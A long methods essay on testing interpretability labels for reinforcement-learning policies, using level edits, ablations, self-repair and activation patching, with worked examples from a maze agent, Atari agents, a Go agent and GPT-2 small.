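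When rival labels describe an object's appearance, the edited level recombines features such as colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 runs, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. They conclude that the agent generalised by colour more than by shape. But the agent might have favoured gems over lines regardless of colour. Offering a choice between a yellow gem and a yellow line, and another between a red line and a yellow line, would test shape and colour separately.

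Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, did this kind of crossing on a large scale. They trained maze agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of objects that can be made from four colours and six shapes. For every pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Averaging over all objects of one colour, or all of one shape, gives a score for that colour or shape.

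Shape usually mattered more than colour in these agents, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues saw in theirs. The result evidently depends on the agent and the objects, so a finding from one policy is weak evidence for how to label a feature in another. Brown and Young also trained some agents on one object and then on a second. Preferences from the first stage persisted, even for colours and shapes that played no part in the second. The rival labels for a feature in such an agent should therefore include the agent's earlier goals.

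### Writing the predictions down

A label is easy to reword after the results are in. If a feature labelled "the cheese is up" turns out to be high when the cheese is to the right, someone can say it stands for where the cheese would normally be. Researchers can prevent this by writing down what each label implies for each kind of level before running any of them.

Suppose a channel is high in training mazes when the mouse has to go up. It could track the route to the cheese, the route to the corner, or the move the policy is about to make. We place the mouse on decision squares where one route starts upwards and the other starts to the right. The three labels then imply the following values for the channel:

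| Cheese / corner / mouse's move | "The way to the cheese is up" | "The way to the corner is up" | "Go up" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up / right / up | High | Low | High |
| Up / right / right | High | Low | Low |
| Right / up / up | Low | High | High |
| Right / up / right | Low | High | Low |

Any two of the labels disagree in at least two rows, so enough levels can separate all three. In a maze where both routes start upwards and the mouse goes up, all three columns would be "High", so the maze would not help tell the labels apart. The written plan should also define what counts as high and specify how many levels of each kind to run and what result would lead the experimenter to drop a label.

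### Channel 121

Another researcher looked for the source of the mouse's wrong turns in the last convolutional layer, near the end of the network. The researcher first compared two mazes that differed only in the position of one wall, so that the mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one and right in the other. Channel 121 differed greatly between them. The researcher added up all the channel's activations in each maze and repeated the comparison with the pair rotated, which gave eight mazes in all. The sum was 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the route to the cheese led up, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six.

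"The way to the cheese is up" was therefore a natural label. In random mazes with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, a sum above 30 meant that the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. The researcher also took 1,000 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse on a decision square and a sum above 30. The way to the cheese was usually not up in these mazes, but the mouse still went up in about 95 per cent of them.

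Channel 73 does the same for moves to the right, and the researcher found its figures strikingly similar to those for channel 121. They show how often each label was correct when the sum was above 30 and the mouse was on a decision square:

| Label for channel 73 | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| "The way to the cheese is right" | 98% | 33% |
| "The way to the corner is right" | 2% | 67% |
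| "Go right" | 98% | 98% |

Only "go right" does well in both columns. The column for the training region also rules out the corner label. Even when the cheese is close to the corner, the two routes diverge at some squares, and there a high sum was associated with the route to the cheese. Such situations are rare in training, but the inequality above shows that they are the ones to look for.

The figures include only mazes with a high sum, so they do not show how often the mouse goes up when channel 121 is low. If it went up in 95 per cent of those mazes as well, the channel would carry no information about the move. This is unlikely, since the mouse went right in 98 per cent of the mazes with a high sum in channel 73, but a complete test would report the rates for both high and low sums. The decision squares also tended to lie closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese was in the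 training region, and the comparison did not control for this.

### How a feature can be wrong

Harding requires that a representation be able to misrepresent, and channel 121 may be an example. If we keep the label "the way to the cheese is up", a high sum is an error whenever the cheese lies in another direction, and the mouse acts on the error by going up. Harding distinguishes this from having no representation at all. A channel that varied at random would not misrepresent the cheese's direction, because it would carry no information about it.

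She also proposes a test in which the experimenter changes the activations to indicate the true state of the property, leaves the information about other properties unchanged, and checks whether the output improves as expected. For channel 121, this means lowering its activation when it is high but the path to the cheese leads right, then checking whether the mouse turns right.

If the mouse does turn right, the channel affects the move, but this does not settle which label is right. "Go up" implies the same result, because lowering an instruction to go up should also free the mouse to go right. The two labels differ on whether the original value was a mistake. Under "go up", it was not, since the mouse did go up. "Go up" is the better label on present evidence because it fits both kinds of maze without a separate explanation for the errors.

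Mazes without cheese would provide a further test, because a channel that tracks the way to the cheese should not be high in them. If the channel's sum still exceeds 30 just when the mouse is about to go up, that supports the label "go up". The cheese-free maze that Trim and Grayston used would be a convenient place to start. Some pairs of properties may be impossible to separate with any level, and Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which of the two the activations represent.

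Not everyone would count a high value of channel 121 as an error, even under the cheese label. Harding notes that a representation can go wrong because the layers before it malfunction or because the inputs have shifted away from those on which the system learned. Some philosophers of representation deny that the second is misrepresentation. The maze network seems to be a case of the second, since its weights are the ones that worked in training and only the position of the cheese has changed. The disagreement affects how an experimenter words the conclusion, but not which levels they choose.

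Failure at the task doesn't by itself show that the feature is wrong. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of someone who reliably gets lost using an accurate map of Toronto because its compass rose is turned the wrong way round. Similarly, a mouse that misses the cheese may have a feature that gives the right direction and later layers that misuse it. To tell where the error lies, we have to record the feature's value, the true direction and the move.

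### Zeroing the channel in 1,000 mazes

The figures so far come from observing channel 121, and a channel that merely copied the policy's decision would produce the same figures. The researcher therefore set the channel to zero for entire runs. Zero is a reasonable choice because the channel is often close to zero anyway.

The test used 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the mouse rarely needs to go up. The mazes were 15 by 15 squares because the policy hardly ever finds cheese in that corner of a 25 by 25 maze. If high values of channel 121 make the mouse go up, removing them should help it find the cheese, but if the channel reliably tracks the way to the cheese, removing it should make the mouse find the cheese less often. The original policy found the cheese in 40 per cent of the mazes and the edited policy in 52 per cent.

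Both policies ran in the same mazes, so we can compare them maze by maze:

| | Original found the cheese | Original did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edited policy found the cheese | 36.6% | 15.7% |
| Edited policy did not | 3.5% | 42.2% |

Mazes in which both policies succeeded or both failed cannot show which is better. That leaves 157 mazes where only the edited policy succeeded and 35 where only the original did. If the edit made no difference, we would expect these 192 to split about evenly. Some disagreement would arise even without an edit if the policy picks its moves at random from its probabilities, but it would go in either direction equally often. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

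χ² = (157 − 35)² / (157 + 35) = 14,884 / 192 ≈ 77.5

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance only 5 per cent of the time, and one this large almost never would. The gain is 12.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 10 to 15. The four percentages add up to 98, so about 20 mazes are unaccounted for. Even if the original policy alone had succeeded in all of them, the statistic would still be about 49.

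Chance therefore does not explain the result, but the test does not establish that the channel makes the mouse go up. Zeroing some other channel might also have raised the success rate. Cheese in the bottom-right corner is a whole side of the maze away from the top-right, so anything that weakens the pull towards the top-right could help. Even an edit that only made the mouse wander more might raise the success rate.

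A control would be to zero another channel from the same layer, with a similar average and spread, in the same 1,000 mazes. Zeroing channel 73 would be even more informative. If that channel makes the mouse go right, zeroing it should lower success when the cheese is at the bottom right. If the cheese is in the top-left corner instead, zeroing channel 121 should lower success and zeroing channel 73 should raise it. General damage to the network is unlikely to produce that pattern.

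The test also doesn't count upward moves. Finding the cheese takes many steps, and success can rise for reasons unrelated to going up. The label "go up" concerns a single step, so the direct measurement is the probability of going up with and without the edit, at every square where the way up is open. If the label is right, the edit should lower this probability most where channel 121 was high and hardly change it where the channel was already near zero. According to Trim and Grayston, the network has 15 outputs for only five actions, so the probability of going up is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that move the mouse up.

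### Earlier tests in Atari games

Before this work on mazes, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) edited games to test explanations of agents based on saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, they found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used such maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with any further experimental evidence.

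Atrey and colleagues suggested stating each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. They then changed the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen. Blurring or masking pixels, as saliency methods do, can produce a picture that the game could never show. Editing the state avoids this, but it can still change more than the experimenter intends, which they call a "fat-hand" intervention. Moving the cheese to the other side of the mouse would be one if it also made the walk longer, because the policy responds to distance as well as direction.

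In Breakout, the player bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. Agents often dig a tunnel through the bricks, and the tunnel is salient, so many people inferred that agents learn to aim at it. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and found that the tunnel's saliency weakened when it moved left and strengthened when it moved right, so the saliency depended partly on location. This undermines the saliency map as evidence of aiming, but it does not settle whether the agent aims at tunnels, because they measured saliency and not where the agent sent the ball.

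For Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, they did measure behaviour. The displayed score was surprisingly salient, possibly because the agent used it to guide its route. They reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down. Each edit changed the reward, usually because the agent died early, but hardly changed the score's saliency. The agent was therefore sensitive to the digits in a way that the maps did not show. The edits also showed the agent scores it would never see in normal play, so the early deaths may partly reflect unfamiliar input.

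A newer example from Pong has the same difficulty. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) describes an agent that reached the maximum score in training but moved the wrong way and missed the ball once the opponent's paddle was hidden. In ordinary play, the opponent follows the ball, so a unit labelled "the ball is high" might instead track the opponent's paddle. Hiding the paddle reveals the dependence, but it also produces a screen unlike any in training. The paper mentions an alternative, an opponent that stops moving after it returns the ball. Both paddles and the ball then stay on the screen, and the opponent's position no longer indicates where the ball is going.

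## Removing the feature, and what backups hide

Unlike editing a level, an *ablation* keeps the policy's observation the same and removes the information that a feature carries in the hidden layer. If the action probabilities change, the policy depended on what the experimenter removed. If they stay the same, the policy may not use the feature, or another part of the network may supply the same information.

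### Four ways to remove a feature

A network's later layers always receive some number, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. The choice of replacement can decide the result. In these formulas, F(*o*) is the feature's value in situation *o*, F̄ is its mean over many situations, *o*′ is another situation drawn at random, and *w* is a direction of length 1 in the hidden layer *h*.

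| Method | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | F(*o*) → 0 |
| Mean ablation | F(*o*) → F̄ |
| Resample ablation | F(*o*) → F(*o*′) |
| Projection | *h* → *h* − (*w* · *h*) *w* |

Zero suits channel 121 of the maze network, but it misleads when a channel is never near zero. Suppose a unit stands at 12 when the goal is on the right and at 10 when it is on the left, and

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−2(F − 11))

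P(right) is then 0.88 or 0.12, as with unit A in the two-unit policy. Setting the unit to its mean, 11, gives 0.50. Setting it to zero gives less than one in a billion, so in practice the agent always goes left. An experimenter who tried only zero might conclude that the unit makes the agent go right.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such replacements on a common scale. They take two matched inputs, *x* and *x*′, that differ in the property of interest, and give each replacement value *v* a dose:

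λ(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here *m* is the midpoint between the feature's values on the two inputs, and Δ is its value on *x*′ minus its value on *x*. A dose of 1 leaves the feature at its value on *x*, 0 removes the difference between the inputs, and −1 gives the feature its value on *x*′. In the example with the goal on the right, *m* is 11 and Δ is −2, so zeroing the unit is a dose of −11. With the goal on the left, it is a dose of +11, which greatly exaggerates the feature instead of removing it.

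Mean ablation can mislead because the mean activation may itself encode something that affects the policy's behaviour. If a unit encodes the cheese's column, its mean encodes the middle column, and the mouse may head there. In the maze network's training mazes, the cheese was always in the top right, so a channel that tracks the cheese would have high average activations there. Mean ablation would then insert a blurred cheese signal near the corner, and the experimenter might mistake the mouse's response for a habit of going to the corner. Averaging over mazes with cheese in all parts avoids this.

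Resampling uses only values the feature actually takes, but a drawn value may match the original. In the two-unit policy, half the draws leave A unchanged and half reverse it, so with the goal on the right P(right) averages 0.50. If 95 per cent of source levels had the goal on the right, P(right) would average 0.84, and A would look almost irrelevant.

Projection suits a feature found with a probe, because it removes one direction from the whole layer. It also removes part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with that one. If the wall direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the cheese direction, then after the cheese direction is projected out, a later layer that reads along the wall direction receives only 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent of the wall signal. Projection also sets the component along *w* to zero, which causes the same problem as zero ablation if that component is normally large,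 but adding the component's mean back solves this.

### What an effect shows

If ablating a feature changes the policy's behaviour, the policy's choice depended on what the experimenter removed, at least in the tested situations. The feature's label could still be wrong. For example, someone might label a unit "the coin is to the right" when it actually tracks the end of a CoinRun level, and removing that unit could still disrupt the agent's running.

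A computer chip makes a good test of such reasoning because engineers already know what every part does. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, simulated all 3,510 transistors in the processor of an early Atari console. They disabled one transistor at a time by holding it permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first picture of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and any one of another 186 stopped only one game.

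Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading", because the 186 transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is specific to a game. It would therefore be wrong to call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". A whole game requires so many computations that losing any of them can ruin the score. They suggest that the experiment would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation. For a policy, the equivalent is a level that requires only one decision, such as a junction with the goal on one side.

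### Removing everything that is active

The weakest ablations remove so much that they would give the same result for almost any feature. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared Atari agents with frozen random convolutional layers and agents in which every layer learns. Norton counted a unit in the next layer, which has 64, as active if its average output was above 0.01, then set all the active units to zero. These are the scores of six Pong agents with the same training recipe:

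| Convolutional layers | Active units | Ordinary score | Score without active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 5 | +14.1 | −21 |
| Frozen | 7 | +18.4 | −21 |
| Frozen | 11 | +18.7 | −21 |
| Trained | 64 | +14.4 | −21 |
| Trained | 64 | +20.6 | −21 |
| Trained | 64 | +20.5 | −21 |

A score of −21 means that the opponent won every point. Norton concludes that the active units carry all the information the task requires. This is true, but the design of the test almost guarantees it. The later layers receive information about the screen only through these 64 units. With the active units set to zero and the others near zero as usual, the later layers receive practically the same input whatever is on the screen. The agent could not respond to the game whether the active units tracked the ball, the paddles or something else, and even if some of them had no influence at all.

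The score also cannot fall below −21. Norton repeated the test at 47 checkpoints during the training of the three frozen agents, and the score was −21 each time, from 5 million steps onwards. Norton takes this as evidence that the active units were necessary from the start. But at 5 million steps the intact agents still played about as badly as a random player, so the ablation could hardly lower their score.

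Removing units one at a time gives more information. In a Pong agent with three active units, zeroing unit 54 lowered the score from +19.4 to +7.4. The unit's activation was nearly the same whichever action the agent chose, and it correlated with the value output (0.52), so Norton calls it a value encoder. However, the value output does not choose actions, so this label cannot explain why the agent played worse. One of the other two units correlated with the value output just as strongly. Perhaps the later layers rely on unit 54's usual level as a constant, so zeroing it shifts every decision. Setting the unit to its mean would test this. If the score stayed near +19, the agent would need the unit's average level but not its variation.

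In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, active units can also have almost no effect on the score. An agent that presses "up" at every step gets about 65 per cent of the best score without looking at the traffic. One frozen agent scored 22.0 with its four active units and 21.9 without them. Norton calls such units "vestigial". Another agent scored 21.1 with no active units at all, because constants in the later layers were enough to move it up the screen. A researcher who only recorded activations could have labelled the first agent's four units without noticing that it did not need them.

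In two other frozen Freeway agents, removing the active units cut the score from about 21 to 0, and Norton counts these units as functional. But an agent can score roughly 21 by always pressing "up", so these agents may also have ignored the traffic, with an always-on unit pushing them towards "up". Zeroing that unit would stop the agent from crossing, even though the unit carried no information about the road. Mean ablation would distinguish a constant push from a response to traffic, because it keeps the unit's average activation and removes only the variation.

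### Replacing moves instead of features

Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, ablated features of an agent that plays Go on a 7 by 7 board. Pravetz sorted the agent's hidden activations into 64 clusters, called concepts, and trained a new policy that receives only the number of the current concept. To ablate a concept, Pravetz let the agent play a random legal move whenever the position belonged to that concept. The intact policy won all its games against the program GnuGo. The losses, from 500 games per concept, were very uneven:

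| Concept | Share of positions | Fall in win rate | Fall per 1% of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 33.0% | 9.4 points | 0.3 points |
| 16 | 15.4% | 48.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 29 | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 6 | 4.6% | 7.2 points | 1.6 points |

Pravetz concludes that the concepts an agent uses most are not always the most important. The numbers support this for the positions but not for the concepts, because the edit replaces the agent's move and leaves the concept unchanged. A second agent that played the same moves with no concepts inside it would lose the same 48.2 points if its moves in those positions were replaced with random ones. Concept 16 may cover positions where one bad move loses the game, and concept 47 may cover positions where most moves are good enough.

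Random moves can also do more harm than missing information. While transferring a policy between agents, Pravetz obtained one that gave the same output for every board and still won 97.2 per cent of its games, so a policy can usually beat this opponent without knowing which concept applies. A better ablation would feed the policy an average over all concepts whenever concept 16 came up, and in equally many other positions for comparison.

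In another experiment, Pravetz did edit the concepts, and changing the concept number changed the chosen move in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 trials. This intervenes on the feature itself, but the policy had no other description of the board, so some dependence on the concepts was built in.

### Comparing one lesion with another

A control intervention shows how much harm any similar edit would do. *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (Banino, Barry and colleagues, 2018) used one to test units that resemble grid cells. Grid cells are neurons in mammals' brains that become active at places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. The researchers trained part of an agent to track its own position, and 21.4 per cent of the units in one layer came to resemble grid cells. Whenever the agent reached the goal, it stored this layer's activations and later used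 them as a record of where the goal was.

The researchers silenced the most grid-like units in the record and, as a control, units that were not grid-like. The agent scored 126.1 on average without the grid-like units and 152.5 without the others. It earned 10 points each time it reached the goal, so the difference is equivalent to between two and three arrivals per episode. General damage from silencing units does not explain that difference. But if the grid-like units had larger or more varied activations than the others, silencing them also removed more of the record, whatever its pattern. A stricter control would use an edit of the same size, as was done when ablating path channels in a Sokoban agent.

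Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, used two lesions that serve as controls for each other. They trained 20 agents to find a goal on an 8 by 8 grid in which every square holds a different object. An agent could move by choosing a direction or by choosing the object on a neighbouring square. They identified the units whose activations best predicted the direction outputs and those that best predicted the object outputs, and silenced each group. Silencing either group did more harm when agents could choose only the type of action that group predicted.

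General damage would not easily produce this crossed pattern, which neuroscientists call a double dissociation. The study's other control, silencing the units that predicted the outputs least, is weaker because silencing almost any other group would do more harm. The researchers found no strong evidence of grid cells in these agents, although the agents often navigated by direction, so a network can navigate this way without grid-like units.

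### When removing a feature changes nothing

An ablation may have no effect because the tested situations leave the policy no real choice, as in a corridor with one way forward. Backups are harder to detect. Give the constructed policy a third unit, C = *s*, which also holds the side of the goal, and let

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−L), with L = 2 clip(A + C, −1, 1)

L is called the logit. The function clip changes any value above 1 to 1 and any value below −1 to −1. Unit B is still present and still has no weight.

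| Units set to 0 | P(towards the goal) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| A | 0.88 |
| B | 0.88 |
| C | 0.88 |
| A and B | 0.88 |
| A and C | 0.50 |

When the goal is on the right, A + C is 2, which clip reduces to 1. Removing only A or only C still leaves a sum of 1, so the result looks the same as removing B, even though A and C together fully determine the action. Setting A to −1 while C stays at 1 makes the sum 0 and lowers P(right) to 0.50, so reversing a unit can reveal an influence that removing it does not.

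A can therefore drive the policy even though the policy does not need it. *Lost in translation*, which discusses how to infer causes from brain lesions, uses the philosophical term "INUS condition" for causes in complex systems. An INUS condition is insufficient by itself but is a necessary part of a set of factors. That set is sufficient for the result, but not necessary, because something else could also produce it. Here, A together with the weights that read it is enough to send the agent right, but so is C together with its weights.

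Some training methods probably encourage such redundancy. Banino and colleagues trained their position-tracking network with dropout, which silenced a random half of the units in the layer at every step. Training a network to work with half of its units missing tends to favour spreading information across many units, so lesioning a few may understate what they contribute.

### Self-repair

Researchers often find that other components of a language model make up for an ablated one without further training, which is known as self-repair. In a well-studied example, the language model GPT-2 small has to decide whether John gave a drink to Mary or to John. Three attention heads, components that move information between words, help it write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name by only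 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects added together.

Compensation can occur without any unit reacting to the loss. Unit C has the same value before and after A is removed, and its contribution becomes visible only because clip no longer hides it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of self-repair instead occurs because some components oppose a signal all the time, and removing the signal removes their opposition.

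This is easy to reproduce in a policy where L = 3A − D and unit D copies A. With the goal on the right, L is 3 − 1 = 2. Removing A also brings D to 0, so L falls by 2, to 0, and P(right) is 0.50. If the experimenter removes A but holds D at its ordinary value of 1, L falls by 3, to −1, and P(right) is 0.27. The drop is smaller in the first experiment because D stops subtracting 1 from L, which could be mistaken for D taking over A's role. Removing A alone correctly measures A's total effect, which is 2, but would be misleading as a measure of its direct contribution, which is 3.

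To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal by different doses in four language models that judged whether statements were true. Of 81 directions in later layers, 68 contributed an amount that rose or fell steadily with the dose, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the effects at intermediate doses well. The account may not hold for policies, because the relation levelled off beyond a dose of −1 and the experiments covered only one kind of question. Unit C would not fit such a line, since with the goal on the right, removing C leaves L unchanged when A is 1 but lowers it by 2 when A is 0 or −1.

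### Removing features together

The remedy for backups is to remove several parts at once and check for an effect that the single ablations do not add up to. Write E for the fall in P(towards the goal). The interaction between A and C is

E(A and C) − E(A) − E(C) = 0.38 − 0 − 0 = 0.38

In the original policy without C, the interaction between A and B is 0.38 − 0.38 − 0 = 0.

Testing every pair in a layer of 64 units takes 2,016 joint ablations, and larger groups quickly become too numerous to test. Gong and colleagues need far fewer ablations because they start by removing one component they already suspect, then measure how much the effect of ablating each other component grows. In the constructed policy, the effect of removing C grows from 0 to 0.38 once A is removed, while the effect of removing B stays at 0. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be identical to an irrelevant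 component in its activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it from the intact network, in which case no score built from those measurements can tell the two apart.

In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by this growth placed a known backup above another head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact network. The researchers also checked whether any equally damaging ablation would have exposed the backups. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the original three in depth and in effect on the output. Removing these instead lowered the figure to 40 per cent, slightly worse than chance, so the backups showed up only when the heads they back up were missing.

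A small policy needs the same control, because each unit added to a joint ablation brings it closer to Norton's blind Pong agents. Eleven channels of the maze network track the cheese, which form 55 pairs and 2,048 possible subsets, few enough to test them all. As a control for each subset size, the experimenter could remove the same number of channels that vary as much but don't track the cheese. If removing all eleven makes the mouse ignore the cheese and the control does not, the channels matter as a group, regardless of what happened when each was removed alone.

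Choosing candidates by how much their activity varies is risky. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* describes a network trained to predict a chaotic time series. The unit with the largest output weight barely varied in activity, but its contribution varied considerably. The unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite pattern.

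Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built a network with known redundant and complementary pairs, so the results of joint ablation could be checked. Experiments that included joint edits recovered the redundancy well but did not reliably find the complementary pairs. Failing to find an interaction is therefore weaker evidence than finding one.

The Shapley value, from game theory, is another way to combine the results. To compute it, we remove every unit, restore them one at a time in random order, and record how much performance rises with each. A unit's Shapley value is its average rise over all orders. Restoring A raises P(towards the goal) by 0.38 if C is still removed, but adds nothing if C has already been restored. The same holds for C, so A and C get 0.19 each, and B gets 0.

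*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) applied this to a network of 19 neurons that plays Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 alone did little harm, but it had the highest Shapley value. The most harmful single cut was to a connection from neuron 0 to itself, even though silencing the neuron also removes that connection.

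Neuron 0 turned out to be the output for doing nothing. One input raises its activity, and its connection to itself lowers it. Cutting only the self-connection made the agent choose to do nothing far too often. Cutting the input as well restored its play. Silencing the whole neuron was harmless because it also removed both effects.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that lesioning one element at a time gave biased results. Whether that holds for neuron 0 depends on the question being asked. The single lesion correctly indicated that the agent can play without it. The neuron's Shapley value is an average over networks with many other parts missing. The intact policy never resembles those networks, so a high value does not show that the policy relies on the neuron in ordinary play. The two cuts together are more informative, because they explain both why the brake matters and why the agent can do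 without the neuron.

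## Swapping the feature between matched situations

Ablating a feature can show that a policy depends on it, but not what its values stand for. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) write in *Causal Abstraction* that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept and do not describe how. *Patching* goes further by giving the feature a value it took in another situation and checking whether the action changes as the feature's label predicts.

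### How to make a swap

Patching needs two situations. The source supplies the feature's value, and the base is where the experimenter inserts it.

1. Run the policy in the source and store the feature's value.
2. Run the policy in the base and record the action probabilities.
3. Run the base again, but replace the feature with the stored value as soon as the network has computed it. The later layers then run as usual.
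4. Compare the action probabilities from the two base runs.

The third step produces π(*a* | *b*, do(F = F(*s*))), where *b* is the base and *s* is the source. When F is a whole channel of the maze network, it is a grid of 256 numbers, and the experimenter replaces all of them.

If the source and base differ only in the labelled property, the size of the change has a natural scale:

share = (P_patched − P_base) / (P_source − P_base)

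In the two-unit policy, P(right) is 0.88 with the goal on the right and 0.12 with it on the left. Patching A's value from the goal-left level into the goal-right level lowers P(right) to 0.12, which is a share of 1 of the effect of moving the goal. Patching B leaves P(right) at 0.88, a share of 0. In the version with a backup unit C, patching A alone gives 0.50, a share of one half, and patching A and C together gives a share of 1. A share of 1 means that the whole effect passes through the patched units, at least for this pair of levels.

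### The matched source

Two mazes usually differ in more than the position of the cheese, so patching channels from one to the other can wrongly seem to confirm the label "where the cheese is". Even if the channels carry only the layout of the walls, patching them from a different maze with the cheese elsewhere may well make the mouse turn another way.

A second swap exposes the mistake. Its source has the cheese in the same square as the base and differs in everything else. If the label is right and complete, this swap should change nothing, because the stored values and the original ones stand for the same thing. The two swaps together separate four possibilities:

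| What the channels contribute to the action | Source with the cheese elsewhere | Source with the cheese in the same place |
|---|---|---|
| The cheese's position only | Action often changes | No change |
| The walls only | Action often changes | Action changes as often |
| Both | Action often changes | Action changes less often |
| Nothing | No change | No change |

The last row is a reason not to run the matched swap alone. A unit with no influence passes it perfectly.

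The experimenter also has to decide what counts as the same feature value in two situations. The labels "the cheese is in this square" and "the cheese is above the mouse" need different sources, because the mouse can move from below the cheese to above it while the cheese stays in its square. Copying the feature from a source where the cheese is in the same square but below the mouse should change the action if the second label is correct, but not if the first is.

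### Eleven channels in 200 mazes

Mini and colleagues made both swaps with the eleven channels they had picked out by eye from the 128 in one layer. They hypothesised that these channels depend on the cheese's absolute position in the image. In the examples they show, the mouse behaved almost exactly as before when the new values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. When the values came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often headed for that place instead if it was near the top-right corner. If the place was far from the corner, the mouse usually ignored it and went towards the top right.

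The researchers then counted how often a swap changed the most probable action at a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed that action in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the source maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

Chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If each maze contributed one swap of each kind, 80 mazes changed under one kind and 22 under the other. We do not know how many changed under both, but at most 102 changed under exactly one, so McNemar's statistic is at least (80 − 22)² / 102 ≈ 33, far above the usual threshold of 3.84.

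The right ceiling for the 40 per cent is how often the action would change if someone really moved the cheese to the source's position in the base maze. That rate would be below 100 per cent, because moving the cheese often leaves the best first step the same, and a mouse already heading for the corner may keep going there. If the rate were 45 per cent, the channels would account for nearly all of the effect, and if it were 80 per cent, they would account for about half. The 40 per cent also counts every change in action, including a turn away from the new position.

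Mini and colleagues infer from the 11 per cent that the channels also affect behaviour weakly through something other than the cheese's position. Alternatively, some of these decisions may have been close to a tie. If the policy gives "up" a probability of 0.41 and "right" 0.40, almost any disturbance can reverse their order. Swapping eleven unrelated channels at the same decision squares would show how many reversals to expect from disturbance alone.

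The study's appendix has such a control, but for a different measure. In 30 mazes, the researchers put the mouse on every free square and averaged the absolute change in the action probabilities. They compared the cheese-tracking channels with eleven others chosen at random:

| Channels swapped | Source with the cheese in the same place | Source with the cheese anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven that track the cheese | 0.88% | 1.26% |
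| Eleven others | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Only the first row shows a larger effect when the cheese's position can vary, as we would expect if the label is right. The increase is modest, because the swap still had 70 per cent of the effect of an unrestricted one when the cheese was in the same place. At the decision squares, the ratio was 11 to 40, or 28 per cent.

Mini and colleagues found the result somewhat weaker than their hypothesis implies. They point out that many tiny shifts can produce the same average as a few decisive ones, and that in most corridors the walls leave the mouse little choice. They also suspect that choosing channels by eye favoured those with large effects on the action, which would explain why 0.88 exceeds 0.60. That bias does not affect comparisons within a row, because both values come from the same channels. On this evidence, the eleven channels carry information about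 the cheese's position that influences the mouse, but they also carry other information.

### Placing an imaginary cheese

If the label is right, researchers should also be able to write a position into the channels by hand. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that corresponds to that activation and ignored the real cheese. When they also replaced the rest of the channel with a constant, slightly negative value, the edit worked about as well. So the position of the positive value seems to matter much more than the pattern around it.

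To measure the effect, they removed the cheese from the maze, targeted each square in turn, and computed a normalised path probability:

P_path = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the *n* moves that lead directly from the start to the target. Taking the *n*th root makes long and short paths comparable. On a path of four moves with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, the chance of making them all in a row is 0.29, and the normalised figure is the fourth root of that, 0.73.

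In 13 by 13 mazes, the normalised probability averaged 0.647 over all squares with the edit to channel 55. Setting one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0 raised the average to 0.695. For a path of ten moves, that increase roughly doubles the chance of walking straight to the target, from 1.3 to 2.6 per cent. The mouse could also reach the target after a detour, which these percentages don't include.

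Both edits had a weaker effect than putting real cheese on the target square. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits outside the eleven channels. The effect may also have been weaker because raising one number only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces. Mini and colleagues chose the strength of the edits to work well, and tuned the +5.5 by hand on a single maze.

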